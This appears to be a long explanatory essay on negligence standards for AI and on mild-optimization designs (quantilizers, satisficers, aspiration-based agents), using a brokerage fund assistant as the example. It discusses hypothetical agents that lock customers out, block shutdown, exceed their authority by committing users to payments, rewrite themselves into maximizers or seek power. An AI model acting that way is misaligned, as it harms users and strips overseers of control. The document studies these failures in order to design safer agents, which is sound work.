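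Other evidence suggests that custom is only part of what people mean by "reasonable". Baumgartner and Kneer studied how people use the word in ordinary text and classified it as evaluative in most cases, meaning that speakers mainly used it to approve of something, not to describe what is typical. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews the experiments and concludes that they count against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral ideal. The ten-country survey by Tobia and colleagues, with 2,351 participants, found a common core in people's judgments across languages and legal systems. These findings suggest that a firm could follow Hand's formula exactly and still lose in front of a jury, though they don't settle what the law ought to require.

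Jurors also know the outcome when they judge whether someone took reasonable care, and it can sway them even though a bad outcome does not prove carelessness. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged therapists who had assessed a possibly dangerous patient. The therapists did the same thing in every version, but 24% of people called the therapist negligent when they read that the patient later became violent, compared with 6% when they read that there was no violence and 9% when they read no outcome.

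### Holding AI to the standard

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes reasonable behaviour as an explicit goal for AI research. Rane argues that AI systems increasingly do things that people used to do, and that the law already has a way to judge how people do them. The reasonable person, Rane stresses, is not the average one, who may occasionally text while driving. Rane also suggests that researchers look at which mistakes a system makes as well as how many. A mistake that a person might have made is easier for others to anticipate and work around than one no person would make.

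Two old cases show how this would work. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's property, ignored repeated warnings that it could catch fire, and then pleaded that he wasn't clever enough to understand the danger. The court still held him to the ordinary standard. Rane concludes that a developer should not be able to excuse harm by saying that everyone knows AI models are erratic. In the other case, from 1949, a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat's role in it was not. Similarly, a developer may be able to predict the kind of harm a model will do without being able to predict its exact error.

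Rane treats the human standard as only a minimum in high-stakes uses such as policing, where algorithms should ideally face more restrictions than people do. Rane does not apply it to systems that are useful because they find solutions no human would, such as programs for playing Go or predicting protein structures, as long as they stay within those tasks. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats compliance with law, including medical standards of care, as a minimum that other alignment methods can build on.

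Negligence law suits AI in one respect, because liability depends on conduct and does not require proof of a guilty state of mind. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI systems are risky agents without intentions, so the law should judge them by objective standards. The people behind the system remain responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes Ayres and Balkin's view that people "should not be able to obtain a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a brokerage would have been negligent for letting a human adviser recommend the leveraged fund without asking any questions, it is equally negligent when its software does so.

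Kolt points out a problem with applying the rules for human agents to AI systems. The law expects more of an agent with special skills, so an AI system built for medicine or finance would face a higher standard than a general-purpose system doing the same work. That seems fair, but it gives wealthy developers a reason not to build specialist systems. Smaller companies with less money to spend on safety might build them instead, so the higher standard could leave customers with worse specialist systems.

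If the standard of care depends on how a developer labels its product, developers have an incentive to call their products general-purpose. Courts could weaken this incentive by tying the standard to the task instead. A general-purpose assistant that a firm offers to customers for choosing investments would then have to meet the standard for investment advice. The developer would gain nothing by calling the assistant general-purpose, though it might respond by having the assistant refuse such tasks.

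A more concrete proposal avoids asking whether an AI system's output was reasonable. Under the "Reasonable Agent Standard" of Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, courts would check whether the developer had built in four safeguards:

- The system describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, financially significant or legally consequential, or that affect third parties.
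- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice that someone may rely on.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- It keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and after the organizers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's standard, the agent should have asked him before committing him to such a sum. Knowingly switching on an autonomous mode may shift some of the blame to the user, but the developer must still provide some checks.

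A court can verify these features by examining the code, interface and logs, which is easier than deciding whether a model reasoned well. But a system can have all four and still give poor advice. The fund assistant could cite its return projections, ask the customer to confirm, and log her agreement to buy the leveraged fund. The confirmation helps her only if it mentions the possible 70% loss, which the score leaves out. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, and that nobody has tested the standard experimentally. The standard is a minimum for the system's design, and the advice still needs a standard of its own.

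### When AI outperforms people

Comparing an AI system with a reasonable person works best while people are at least as good at the task as the AI. Once the AI is clearly better, "what a reasonable person would do" could mean what people can do unaided, what they would do with the AI, or what the AI would do alone.

On the economic reading, the required care rises as cheap, effective precautions become available. Suppose that a second AI model can check each of the brokerage's recommendations for $1 and reduces bad ones from 0.2% to 0.05%. The check prevents $30 of expected loss per recommendation, so the firm must run it even if no human adviser has ever made so few mistakes. Human review would still cost $50 and could now prevent at most $10. Better AI therefore raises the standard and weakens the case for requiring human review. This conclusion assumes that the expected losses include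 rare disasters. A single flaw in a widely used model could put a million customers into the same bad fund in the same week, and the firm might not have the money to compensate them.

The economic reading also applies to people who decline to use AI. An adviser who works without the $1 check looks much like a tug owner who wouldn't buy a radio. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott went further and argued that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should judge human defendants by what a computer would have done. Some people couldn't meet that standard, which sounds harsh, but some already can't meet the one in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Often the fairer complaint would be that the person chose to do the task unaided, not that they did it badly.

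If reasonable care is instead a threshold fixed at competent human conduct, it doesn't rise as AI improves. Developers would know what they had to achieve, but the standard would gradually fall behind what AI could do. If good human advisers make a bad recommendation 0.4% of the time, a firm could run a cheap model that does no better and keep the savings, even if another available model made an eighth as many errors. But a better record than a human's would not always protect the firm. Courts judge negligence by the particular act, so a driver with a perfect record is still negligent for running a red light. Likewise, an AI system that outperforms human advisers overall could fail the human standard by making a bad recommendation where any adviser would have made a good one.

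Keating's emphasis on reciprocity gives a different reason to be cautious about performance figures. Drivers expose one another to roughly similar risks, and each benefits from being able to drive. An AI system bears no risk, and the firm that profits from it may bear little. A lower accident rate makes the risk easier to justify to the people exposed to it, but they can still object if the firm could have protected them better and chose to save the money.

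Under *Bolam*, the standard would change as professional practice did. A doctor who worked without AI would meet it for as long as a responsible body of doctors did the same and could defend it. The standard would become a problem once most doctors relied on AI. Agreement among doctors is evidence for a treatment partly because they have reached their views somewhat independently. If they all consult the same two or three models, their agreement may reflect only what those models recommend, and a developer could defend its system by citing a professional consensus that the system had created.

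Jurors who judge as Tobia's participants did would probably raise the standard as AI improved, but not all the way to the best available performance. The standard would depend largely on whom they included in the average. The participants did not judge AI systems, so it is unclear whether jurors would compare the brokerage's assistant with human advisers or with other assistants.

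## How does a quantilizer work, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary options, such as the things people would do in its place. It scores lower than a maximizer, but there is a mathematical limit on its expected harm, even if the score is wrong. That limit is a multiple of the harm expected from the ordinary options, so it protects less when those options are more harmful. It also protects less as the agent makes more decisions.

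### One pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A penalty for side effects would not be enough to produce this behaviour, because the system would try as hard as it could to minimise the measured side effects, and a subtle flaw in the measure could lead it to do something bizarre. The entry therefore treats mildness and low impact as separate properties, both desirable.

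Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference on AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes a system tasked with curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first. A maximizer with a carelessly written objective might choose that plan, but people who try to cure cancer almost never do, so a quantilizer that starts from their behaviour is unlikely to choose it either.

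### The algorithm

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution over the options.
2. Rank the options by proxy score, from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking until the options' base probabilities add up to q, and discard everything below that point. If the cut falls within an option, keep only the part of its probability needed to reach q.
4. Draw one option at random from what is left, in proportion to the remaining probabilities.

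The fraction q refers to probability, not to the number of options. In the fund example, the base distribution is the human advisers' 1,000 choices. With q = 0.1, the assistant keeps the 100 choices with the highest projected returns. These are one choice of the leveraged fund, nine of the world stock fund, 60 of the balanced fund, and 30 of the 500 choices of the short-term bond fund. The assistant then picks one of the 100 at random.

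| Agent | Short-term bond | Balanced | World stock | Leveraged | Average score | Average loss in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the advisers (q = 1) | 50% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% | $1,725 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% | $3,090 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 30% | 60% | 9% | 1% | 5.4% | $8,250 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 7.5% | $23,100 |
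| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12% | $42,000 |

(The copy of the advisers also chooses the money-market fund 40% of the time and the brokerage's own bond fund 3% of the time.)

With q = 0.1, the customer has only a 1% chance of ending up in the leveraged fund, which a maximizer would choose every time. But she has a 70% chance of getting one of the three funds that are too risky for her, compared with 7% if a human adviser had chosen. Advisers choose these funds fairly often, and the faulty score ranks them at the top. A quantilizer is therefore good at avoiding disasters that are very rare in the base distribution, but bad at avoiding ordinary mistakes that the score rewards.

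### Why expected harm rises at most 1/q-fold

Write p(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The options that survive the cut have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. An option that falls partly below the cut gets less than p(a)/q, and a discarded option gets zero. For every option, then,

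Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does and the score leaves out. Harm can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The expected harm of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected harm of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

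The proof works for any non-negative c, so nobody has to know what the harm is. The fund assistant's designers forgot about bad years, but the limit still holds for bad-year losses. The advisers' choices lose $1,725 on average in a bad year, so the limit for q = 0.1 is $17,250. The actual average loss of $8,250 is well below it. For q = 0.01 the limit is $172,500, which is correct but useless to a customer who has only $60,000 to lose.

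### The sense in which it is optimal

The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any agent whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution under every non-negative harm function.

Suppose an agent chooses some option a with probability greater than p(a)/q, and a is the only harmful option, with a harm of 1/p(a). The base distribution then has an expected harm of 1, while the agent's is greater than 1/q, which breaks the requirement. So the agent can choose each option a with probability at most p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those limits by giving the best-scoring option all the probability it is allowed, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1.

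An agent that meets the requirement can never choose an option that has zero probability in the base. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this rules out many methods that combine imitation with optimization. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human demonstrations usually settles on one option. If the options form a continuum, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel, any single option has zero probability in the base, and there is no limit to how much hidden harm the chosen option could do.

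Best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, meets the requirement if n is no more than 1/q. The agent can't choose an option it hasn't drawn, and the chance that an option turns up in n draws is at most n × p(a). But best-of-n gets a somewhat lower score for the same limit on harm. The best of 100 draws averages about the 99th percentile of the base distribution, while a 0.01-quantilizer averages the 99.5th.

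The optimality result applies to designers who know nothing about the harm except how much the base does on average. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they know that the score leaves out bad years, they can remove the funds that lose too much.

### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the score but weakens the limit on harm. If actions from the base distribution cause an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's true expected value is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the fund example, suppose k is $100 per customer and the score is the projected return on $60,000.

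| q | Expected score | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,387 | $100 | $2,287 |
| 0.5 | $2,808 | $200 | $2,608 |
| 0.1 | $3,240 | $1,000 | $2,240 |
| 0.01 | $4,500 | $10,000 | −$5,500 |

Of these four settings, q = 0.5 has the best guarantee. If k were $1,000, copying the advisers would be better than any of the others. The right q depends on how much harm the score misses, and designers who knew that could probably have written a better score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises this problem and describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents that learn from a faulty reward signal, lists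 as an open problem the question of when such an agent could adjust its own threshold instead of relying on one set by hand.

Sometimes no value of q works well. If every high-scoring option is harmful, an agent with a small q chooses only among harmful options, while one with a large q may choose a mediocre option. Drawing instead from all options that score within, say, 10% of the maximum would exclude the mediocre options but make a harmful choice more likely. In the fund example, only the leveraged fund comes within 10% of the top score, so the agent would always choose it.

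A more promising fix is to make sure a safe option scores well and then cap the score at that level. If the fund assistant counts any return above 4.5% as 4.5%, four funds tie for first place, which together have 57% of the base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among tied options in proportion to their base probabilities will then pick the short-term bond fund 88% of the time, up from 30%. The result is the same for every q up to 0.57, so the designers no longer need to set q precisely. But they do have to know that 4.5% is a return the customer can get without much risk.

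### An agent that acts all day

Suppose that one in a million of the things people do in some job is disastrous. A 0.01-quantilizer can make disasters at most 100 times as likely, or one in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but a busy AI agent that makes one decision a second gets through 10,000 of them in less than three hours. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is then as high as

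1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

People making the same 10,000 decisions would have about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The limit on expected harm still holds, since the expected number of disasters is at most 1 for the quantilizer, compared with 0.01 for people. Whether that is tolerable depends on the disaster. A brokerage can compensate the one customer in 10,000 it puts into a ruinous fund, but 9,999 good decisions don't make up for one that destroys a power grid. To keep the risk over 10,000 decisions to about 2%, the designers would have to set q at 0.5, which would make the quantilizer barely selective.

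The calculation also assumes that each decision does separate harm. When harm comes from a combination of acts, the factors of 1/q multiply. For example, a trading program might have a base distribution that buys or sells one share each minute with equal probability. With q = 0.5, it can always pick whichever act it scores higher, and neither act is more than twice as likely as normal. Yet over 1,000 minutes it can produce any pattern of trades, including one that writes a harmful computer program into a log file that another machine will run. The base distribution would produce that pattern with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

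### Quantilizing whole policies

Designers can prevent this by applying the quantilizer to policies, which are complete plans for how to act in every situation. The agent ranks whole days of conduct by their total score and draws one from the top fraction q. No pattern of behaviour over the day can then be more than 1/q times as likely as in the base. With q = 0.5, the harmful pattern of trades would be at most twice as likely as in the base, so it would still practically never happen.

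The drawback of quantilizing over whole sets of choices is that the agent improves very little on the base. If the fund assistant quantilizes each of 10,000 customers' choices separately with q = 0.01, its average score rises from 3.98% to 7.5%. If it draws one set of 10,000 choices from the top 1% of such sets, the average score rises only to about 4.00%, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many choices and even the best 1% of sets are close to average. The small gain is welcome in this example, since the higher scores came from riskier funds, but an agent with a score that measured the right thing would lose nearly all the benefit.

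The guarantee doesn't improve for separate disasters either. People have about a 1% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions, so the guarantee only limits the agent's chance to 100 times that, or nearly 100%, which is worse than the 63% for separate decisions. The agent would reach nearly 100% only if the days with the highest totals were exactly the days that contained a disaster. This is unlikely unless a disaster raises the score enormously, because one act has little effect on a total over 10,000 decisions.

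A compromise is possible when harm is a sum of separate penalties for the situations an agent passes through. The designers can limit how often the agent reaches each situation compared with the base policy, and let it optimize within those limits. If there are finitely many situations and acts, a computer can find the best such policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which makes this about as practical as ordinary optimization. But the assumption of separate penalties excludes harms like the trading pattern, where each trade is harmless by itself and only the sequence does damage.

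### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting each one, but they do need to know that the heap isn't mostly rotten.

Records of human conduct are an obvious source, but it takes many of them to show that disasters are rare. If 1,000 recorded choices include no disaster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 30%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the designers would need about three million records without a disaster. They would also need to be able to tell whether a recorded choice was a disaster.

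Customary professional conduct is an attractive base because professionals have already been trained and supervised. A quantilizer built on it resembles the *Bolam* test for doctors, and both inherit the profession's faults. If most advisers push their own firm's funds, a court that defers to them will excuse the practice and a quantilizer that imitates them will repeat it. The quantilizer is less strict than the court in one way, because its base also includes irresponsible practitioners, such as the one adviser in 1,000 who chose the leveraged fund.

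For tasks with too few records, designers can use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples like those in its training data. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Sampling many descriptions and choosing from the best gives a quantilizer. One danger is that the model will write as someone who merely believes they are good. Another is deception, which becomes more likely with more selection. A few samples might yield a capable biologist's plan, and many more might yield that biologist's best idea ever, but an extremely high-scoring sample could also be the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

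Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the generative model, because it makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human-like behaviour, not safer than the generative model itself. The reply is fair, but it means that designers should quantilize only if simply copying human conduct isn't good enough for the job.

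An accurate model can also leave the quantilizer with too little to choose from. If the model predicts almost exactly what a particular person would do in a particular situation, it assigns nearly all of the probability to one act. The remaining options may then reflect the model's errors more than anything a person might do, and a quantilizer with a small q would select from those errors. A base distribution that describes many different people reduces this problem, but it also includes worse judgement.

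Computing time is a further obstacle. Finding one option from the top 1% takes about 100 draws, and one from the top millionth takes about a million. Designers could train a second model to produce the selected outputs directly, but that model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the proof would not strictly apply. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

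### Acts that are harmless because few people do them

The proof treats the harm of each option as fixed, however often the agent chooses it. But the harm of many human acts depends on how often people do them. One person who withdraws all their savings from a bank does no harm, while a hundred thousand people who do it on the same day may bring down the bank.

Suppose the fund assistant serves 100,000 customers with $60,000 each. Human advisers would have put 6,000 of them into the balanced fund, for a total of $360 million. A 0.1-quantilizer puts 60,000 of them into it, for a total of $3.6 billion. If they all need their money after three years, the fund has to sell a lot at once, which may push down the price for everyone. The advisers' record doesn't include this harm because the advisers never caused it. Quantilizing the whole policy would help, since human advisers acting separately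 would almost never put 60,000 of the customers into that fund. But the base must then describe the combined behaviour of all the advisers. If real advisers disagree with one another, copying one adviser's habits 100,000 times would not give the same result.

### Tasks that people rarely accomplish

A quantilizer can't do much that people never do. If the base is what good people would write when asked to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, most of it will be failed attempts. Arbital argues more broadly that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely to begin with, a quantilizer probably won't achieve them.

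How serious this is depends on whether success is more common in the base than disaster. Suppose one human attempt in 10,000 succeeds and one in a million is disastrous. With q = 1/10,000 and a score that ranks the successes highest, the quantilizer will usually succeed. Disaster becomes at most 10,000 times as likely, so its probability is at most 1%. If success is as rare as disaster, at one in a million, the designers need q = 1/1,000,000, and the limit on the probability of disaster rises to 100%. In general, when success has probability s and disaster has probability d, the guaranteed limit is about d/s. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people sometimes do well and very seldom do catastrophically. Many ordinary professional tasks fit this description, but the unprecedented projects for which people most want superhuman AI often don't.

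### Hidden benefits

The proof also assumes that the score never leaves out anything good. Ordinary acts often have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. For example, a remark to a stranger may lead to a happy marriage or a fatal car journey. These effects may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could keep the harmful acts and discard the beneficial ones. MIRI lists this among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly.

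Carey extends the guarantee to cover limited hidden benefits. If no option is more than b better than its score suggests, and hidden effects in the base average no worse than −k, then the quantilizer's hidden effects average at least

−k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

Suppose hidden effects cancel out in the base, so k is zero, and b is $100. A 0.01-quantilizer could still lose $9,900 per decision. This happens if 99% of ordinary acts have a hidden benefit of $100, the other 1% have a hidden loss of $9,900, and the score ranks that 1% at the top.

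The best strategy depends on which hidden effects have a limit:

| Hidden harm | Hidden benefit | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilize |
| Limited | Unlimited | Copy the base or maximize the score, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Copy the base exactly |

When harm has a limit, a maximizer's result can't fall below its high score by more than that limit, and a compromise between maximizing and copying the base has a worse guarantee than the better of the two. When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, any departure from the base makes some act more common and another less common. If the more common act has an enormous hidden harm and the less common one has an equally large hidden benefit, the two cancel out under the base, but the agent that departed from it does worse. A designer may reasonably think these worst cases far-fetched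 for an assistant that chooses among six funds, but they are harder to dismiss for a system whose decisions affect millions of people for decades.

### Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

A mild optimizer isn't much use if it hands its work to a maximizer. An agent that aims only to reach a threshold may do this, because a maximizer would reach the threshold too. MIRI argues that a quantilizer has some protection, since it will rarely build or hire a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

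Both can be right, because a quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. Financial advisers hardly ever write software that searches for the highest return regardless of the consequences, so a 0.01-quantilizer that copies them will seldom do so either. But machine-learning engineers build maximizers as part of their job, so building one would be ordinary behaviour for an agent that helps with AI research and takes their conduct as its base.

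## Does aiming at enough stop an agent from going to extremes?

Aiming at enough does not, by itself, stop an agent from going to extremes. It removes the agent's reason to prefer an extreme plan, but such a plan usually reaches the threshold too, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. How much this matters, and which safeguard is needed, depends on the design. An agent can accept any plan whose expected score reaches a certain level, maximize its chance of reaching a capped score, or try neither to fall short of a target nor to exceed it.

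### Any plan that reaches the level

In the fund example, five of the six funds reach the 4% aspiration level. If the assistant picks one of the five at random, it chooses the leveraged technology fund 20% of the time. That is better than a maximizer would do, but human advisers almost never chose that fund. Raising the aspiration level makes the assistant more likely to choose it. At 5%, three funds pass, so the chance is one in three. At 8%, the leveraged fund is the only one that passes.

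Requiring only that the expected score reach a set level also permits wild gambles. A bet that pays $62.4 billion with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $62,400. That is 4% more than the customer's $60,000, so the bet meets that level, although she would almost certainly lose everything.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described a more general problem. Let U be the score. Replacing a satisficer with an equally capable maximizer can't lower the expected score, unless other agents punish maximizers:

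E[U if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U].

If a satisficer has any plan that reaches the level it aims for, it can also reach that level by turning itself into a maximizer, which would carry out the plan or improve on it. This may be the easier route when the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code.

The word "want" in the title is a little stronger than this argument supports. Commenters correctly objected that an agent whose present plan already reaches the level has no need to change. The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but whether the satisficer becomes one depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

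Sometimes, though, a satisficer can meet its aspiration level only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Armstrong gives an example that he credits to a commenter, BruceyB. A game show contestant with an aspiration level of 9 faces a coin toss. If the contestant loses, the prize is worth 8. A winner is offered 9 but gets 10 by refusing it. A satisficer can predict that it will accept the 9, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its level. If it turns itself into a maximizer before the toss, it will refuse the 9, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets its level.

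An agent that chooses a complete strategy at the start avoids the rewriting. It can adopt the strategy "refuse the first offer", and in other situations, where several strategies meet the threshold, it has no special reason to take the highest-scoring one. But it might still delegate by building a second program that gathers as much of some resource as possible, and that program may carry on after the agent has what it needs. A plain threshold lacks even the protection that a quantilizer gets from its base distribution.

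Another idea from the discussion was to require that the expected score never fall below the level. An agent could meet this requirement by shutting off its sources of information once its expected score reaches the level, since the expectation can't fall if the agent learns nothing new.

### Maximizing the chance of enough

With a capped score, the assistant turns down the billion-dollar gamble. If it counts any wealth above $62,400 as $62,400, the bet has an expected score of about six cents. A simpler version of the cap gives a score of 1 for enough and 0 for anything less, so an agent that maximizes the expected score maximizes the probability of getting enough.

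Suppose the assistant scores 1 if the customer has her $60,000 in three years and 0 otherwise. It has no use for the leveraged fund. But it still compares plans like these:

| Plan | Chance that she has her $60,000 |
|---|---|
| Put the money in the money-market fund and leave it there | 99% |
| Also check the account every day for errors and fraud | 99.9% |
| Also take over her passwords, block withdrawals and keep the brokerage from switching the assistant off | 99.99% |

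The assistant chooses the last plan. The first would have been enough for almost any customer, but the assistant compares plans only by their chance of success, and 99.99% is higher than 99%. It would then keep adding precautions, because another one could always raise the chance further, for example to 99.999%. Armstrong describes a similar agent that has made all the paperclips it needs and then counts them obsessively.

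Designers can subtract the cost of precautions from the score. If success is worth $60,000, raising its probability from 99% to 99.99% is worth 0.0099 × $60,000 = $594, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $54. An assistant that put a fair price on locking the customer out of her own account would never do it for $54. But the designers have to think to include that price. If they count only computing time, the plan that locks her out may cost a few cents.

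They could instead tell the assistant that a 99% chance is enough. The last plan also passes that test, so this is the previous design with a probability in place of the projected return. To exclude the last plan, they would also have to set an upper limit, for example by asking for a chance between 98.5% and 99.5%.

### A target with two sides

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and a group of volunteers called SatisfIA have developed agents that work this way. The goal, which they call an aspiration, is a value or range of values for the expected total of some quantity. The agent doesn't treat more of the quantity as better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general version of the method, but it is easiest to follow with one quantity and an exact target.

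Suppose the customer has bought her home and asks an assistant to order 50 paving stones. It can go to a merchant, who sells between 40 and 80 stones, or to a clearance seller, who has sold out half the time and otherwise sells between 20 and 160. It can also do nothing. The assistant proceeds as follows:

1. For every situation it could reach, it works out the lowest and highest expected number of stones it could still get. The range is 40 to 80 at the merchant's. For a trip to the clearance seller it is 10 to 80, since half of those trips bring nothing.
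2. It compares the target with the range of each action. Both trips allow an average of 50.
3. It picks an action. If the target lies outside the action's range, it mixes that action with another on the opposite side. For a target of 30, it could go to the merchant for 40 stones with a probability of 75% and otherwise do nothing.
4. After seeing what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

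At the merchant's, the new target is again 50. For the clearance seller, 50 is four-sevenths of the way from 10 to 80. If the seller has stones, the new target is four-sevenths of the way from 20 to 160, which is 100. If the seller has none, the new target is 0. The average of 100 and 0 is 50, as required.

This works in general because the relative position, λ, stays the same. If an action's range runs from Qmin to Qmax, its target is

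T = Qmin + λ(Qmax − Qmin).

Qmin is the average, over everything that could happen next, of the agent's immediate gain plus the lowest amount it can still get. Qmax is the same average with the highest amount. Setting each later target at the same λ therefore gives an average total of exactly T. Induction backwards from the last step, where nothing remains to be gained, proves that the expected total equals the target if the target is within reach at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct.

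The guarantee covers only the average, so the customer who wanted 50 stones may get 100 or none. An agent could also go to the merchant for 80 stones with a probability of 62.5% and otherwise do nothing, which averages 50 by combining the most extreme plans available. The upper limit on the customer's chance of keeping her deposit has the same weakness, because an assistant could take over her passwords 99% of the time and deliberately lose the money the other 1%, keeping her overall chance at about 99%.

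Limits on several quantities at once can rule out many of these mixtures. The customer might ask for 50 stones on average, with at most a 5% chance of fewer than 40 and at most a 5% chance of more than 60. The clearance seller then fails as the main plan, because half of those trips bring nothing. Dima and colleagues allow limits on both the probabilities of events and expected quantities. Their example is a shopper who should buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, so the instruction has to specify the trade-offs.

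With one quantity, the results the agent can achieve form an interval. With two, they form a polygon, which can have many corners. The algorithm replaces the polygon with a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. In general, it needs one more policy than there are quantities. At each step, the agent chooses one action freely and several others that could balance it, then gives the free action the largest probability that keeps the average within the aspiration. Designers can use the free choice to favour safer actions.

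Once the agent has its reference policies, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions and polynomially with the number of quantities. The paper gives no proven bound on the time needed to find those policies, though experiments on random environments suggest that it grows only in proportion to the number of quantities.

The agent can also start as a satisficer, with a target range that reaches up to the maximum, such as "at least 50". The range usually shrinks as the agent acts, and later ranges may end below the maximum, which makes the agent less prone to extremes than an ordinary satisficer. Still, the method does not remove maximizing entirely. With one quantity, the agent has to calculate the maximizing plan to know what is within reach, even if it never follows that plan. If the target is the highest value within reach, the agent has to follow it. The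 proof also assumes a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

### Why satisficers may still seek power

An agent can reach many more outcomes if it keeps running than if it is switched off, so agents with very different goals have a reason to keep running and keep their options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for maximizers in 2021. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many other ways of choosing, including satisficing.

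One example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in the four where death doesn't score 10. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes scoring at least 3 always survives when death scores 0, which happens in two of the six cases. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer survives half the time. Averaged over all six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer.

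The general proof relies on swapping scores. If an agent's scores make it prefer death, swapping the scores of death and the cherry makes it prefer to survive, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. At least twice as many arrangements of the scores therefore favour survival as favour death. If staying alive leads to n copies of the outcomes available otherwise, the ratio is at least n to one. The paper calls an agent retargetable if changing its scores redirects its choices in this way.

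The result holds for any agent that chooses among outcomes using only their expected scores, including agents that minimize their score, agents that take the best of several random draws, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It also holds for an agent that picks at random among plans whose expected score equals a target, so adding an upper limit does not avoid the problem.

Some designs fall outside the theorem. A quantilizer that starts from human conduct favours what people usually do, regardless of how those actions score. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it examines, so its choice depends on the order of the options. If "ask the customer" comes first, the agent will often do that and never consider anything more drastic. An aspiration-based agent can also fall outside the theorem if it chooses actions partly for reasons unrelated to their expected totals.

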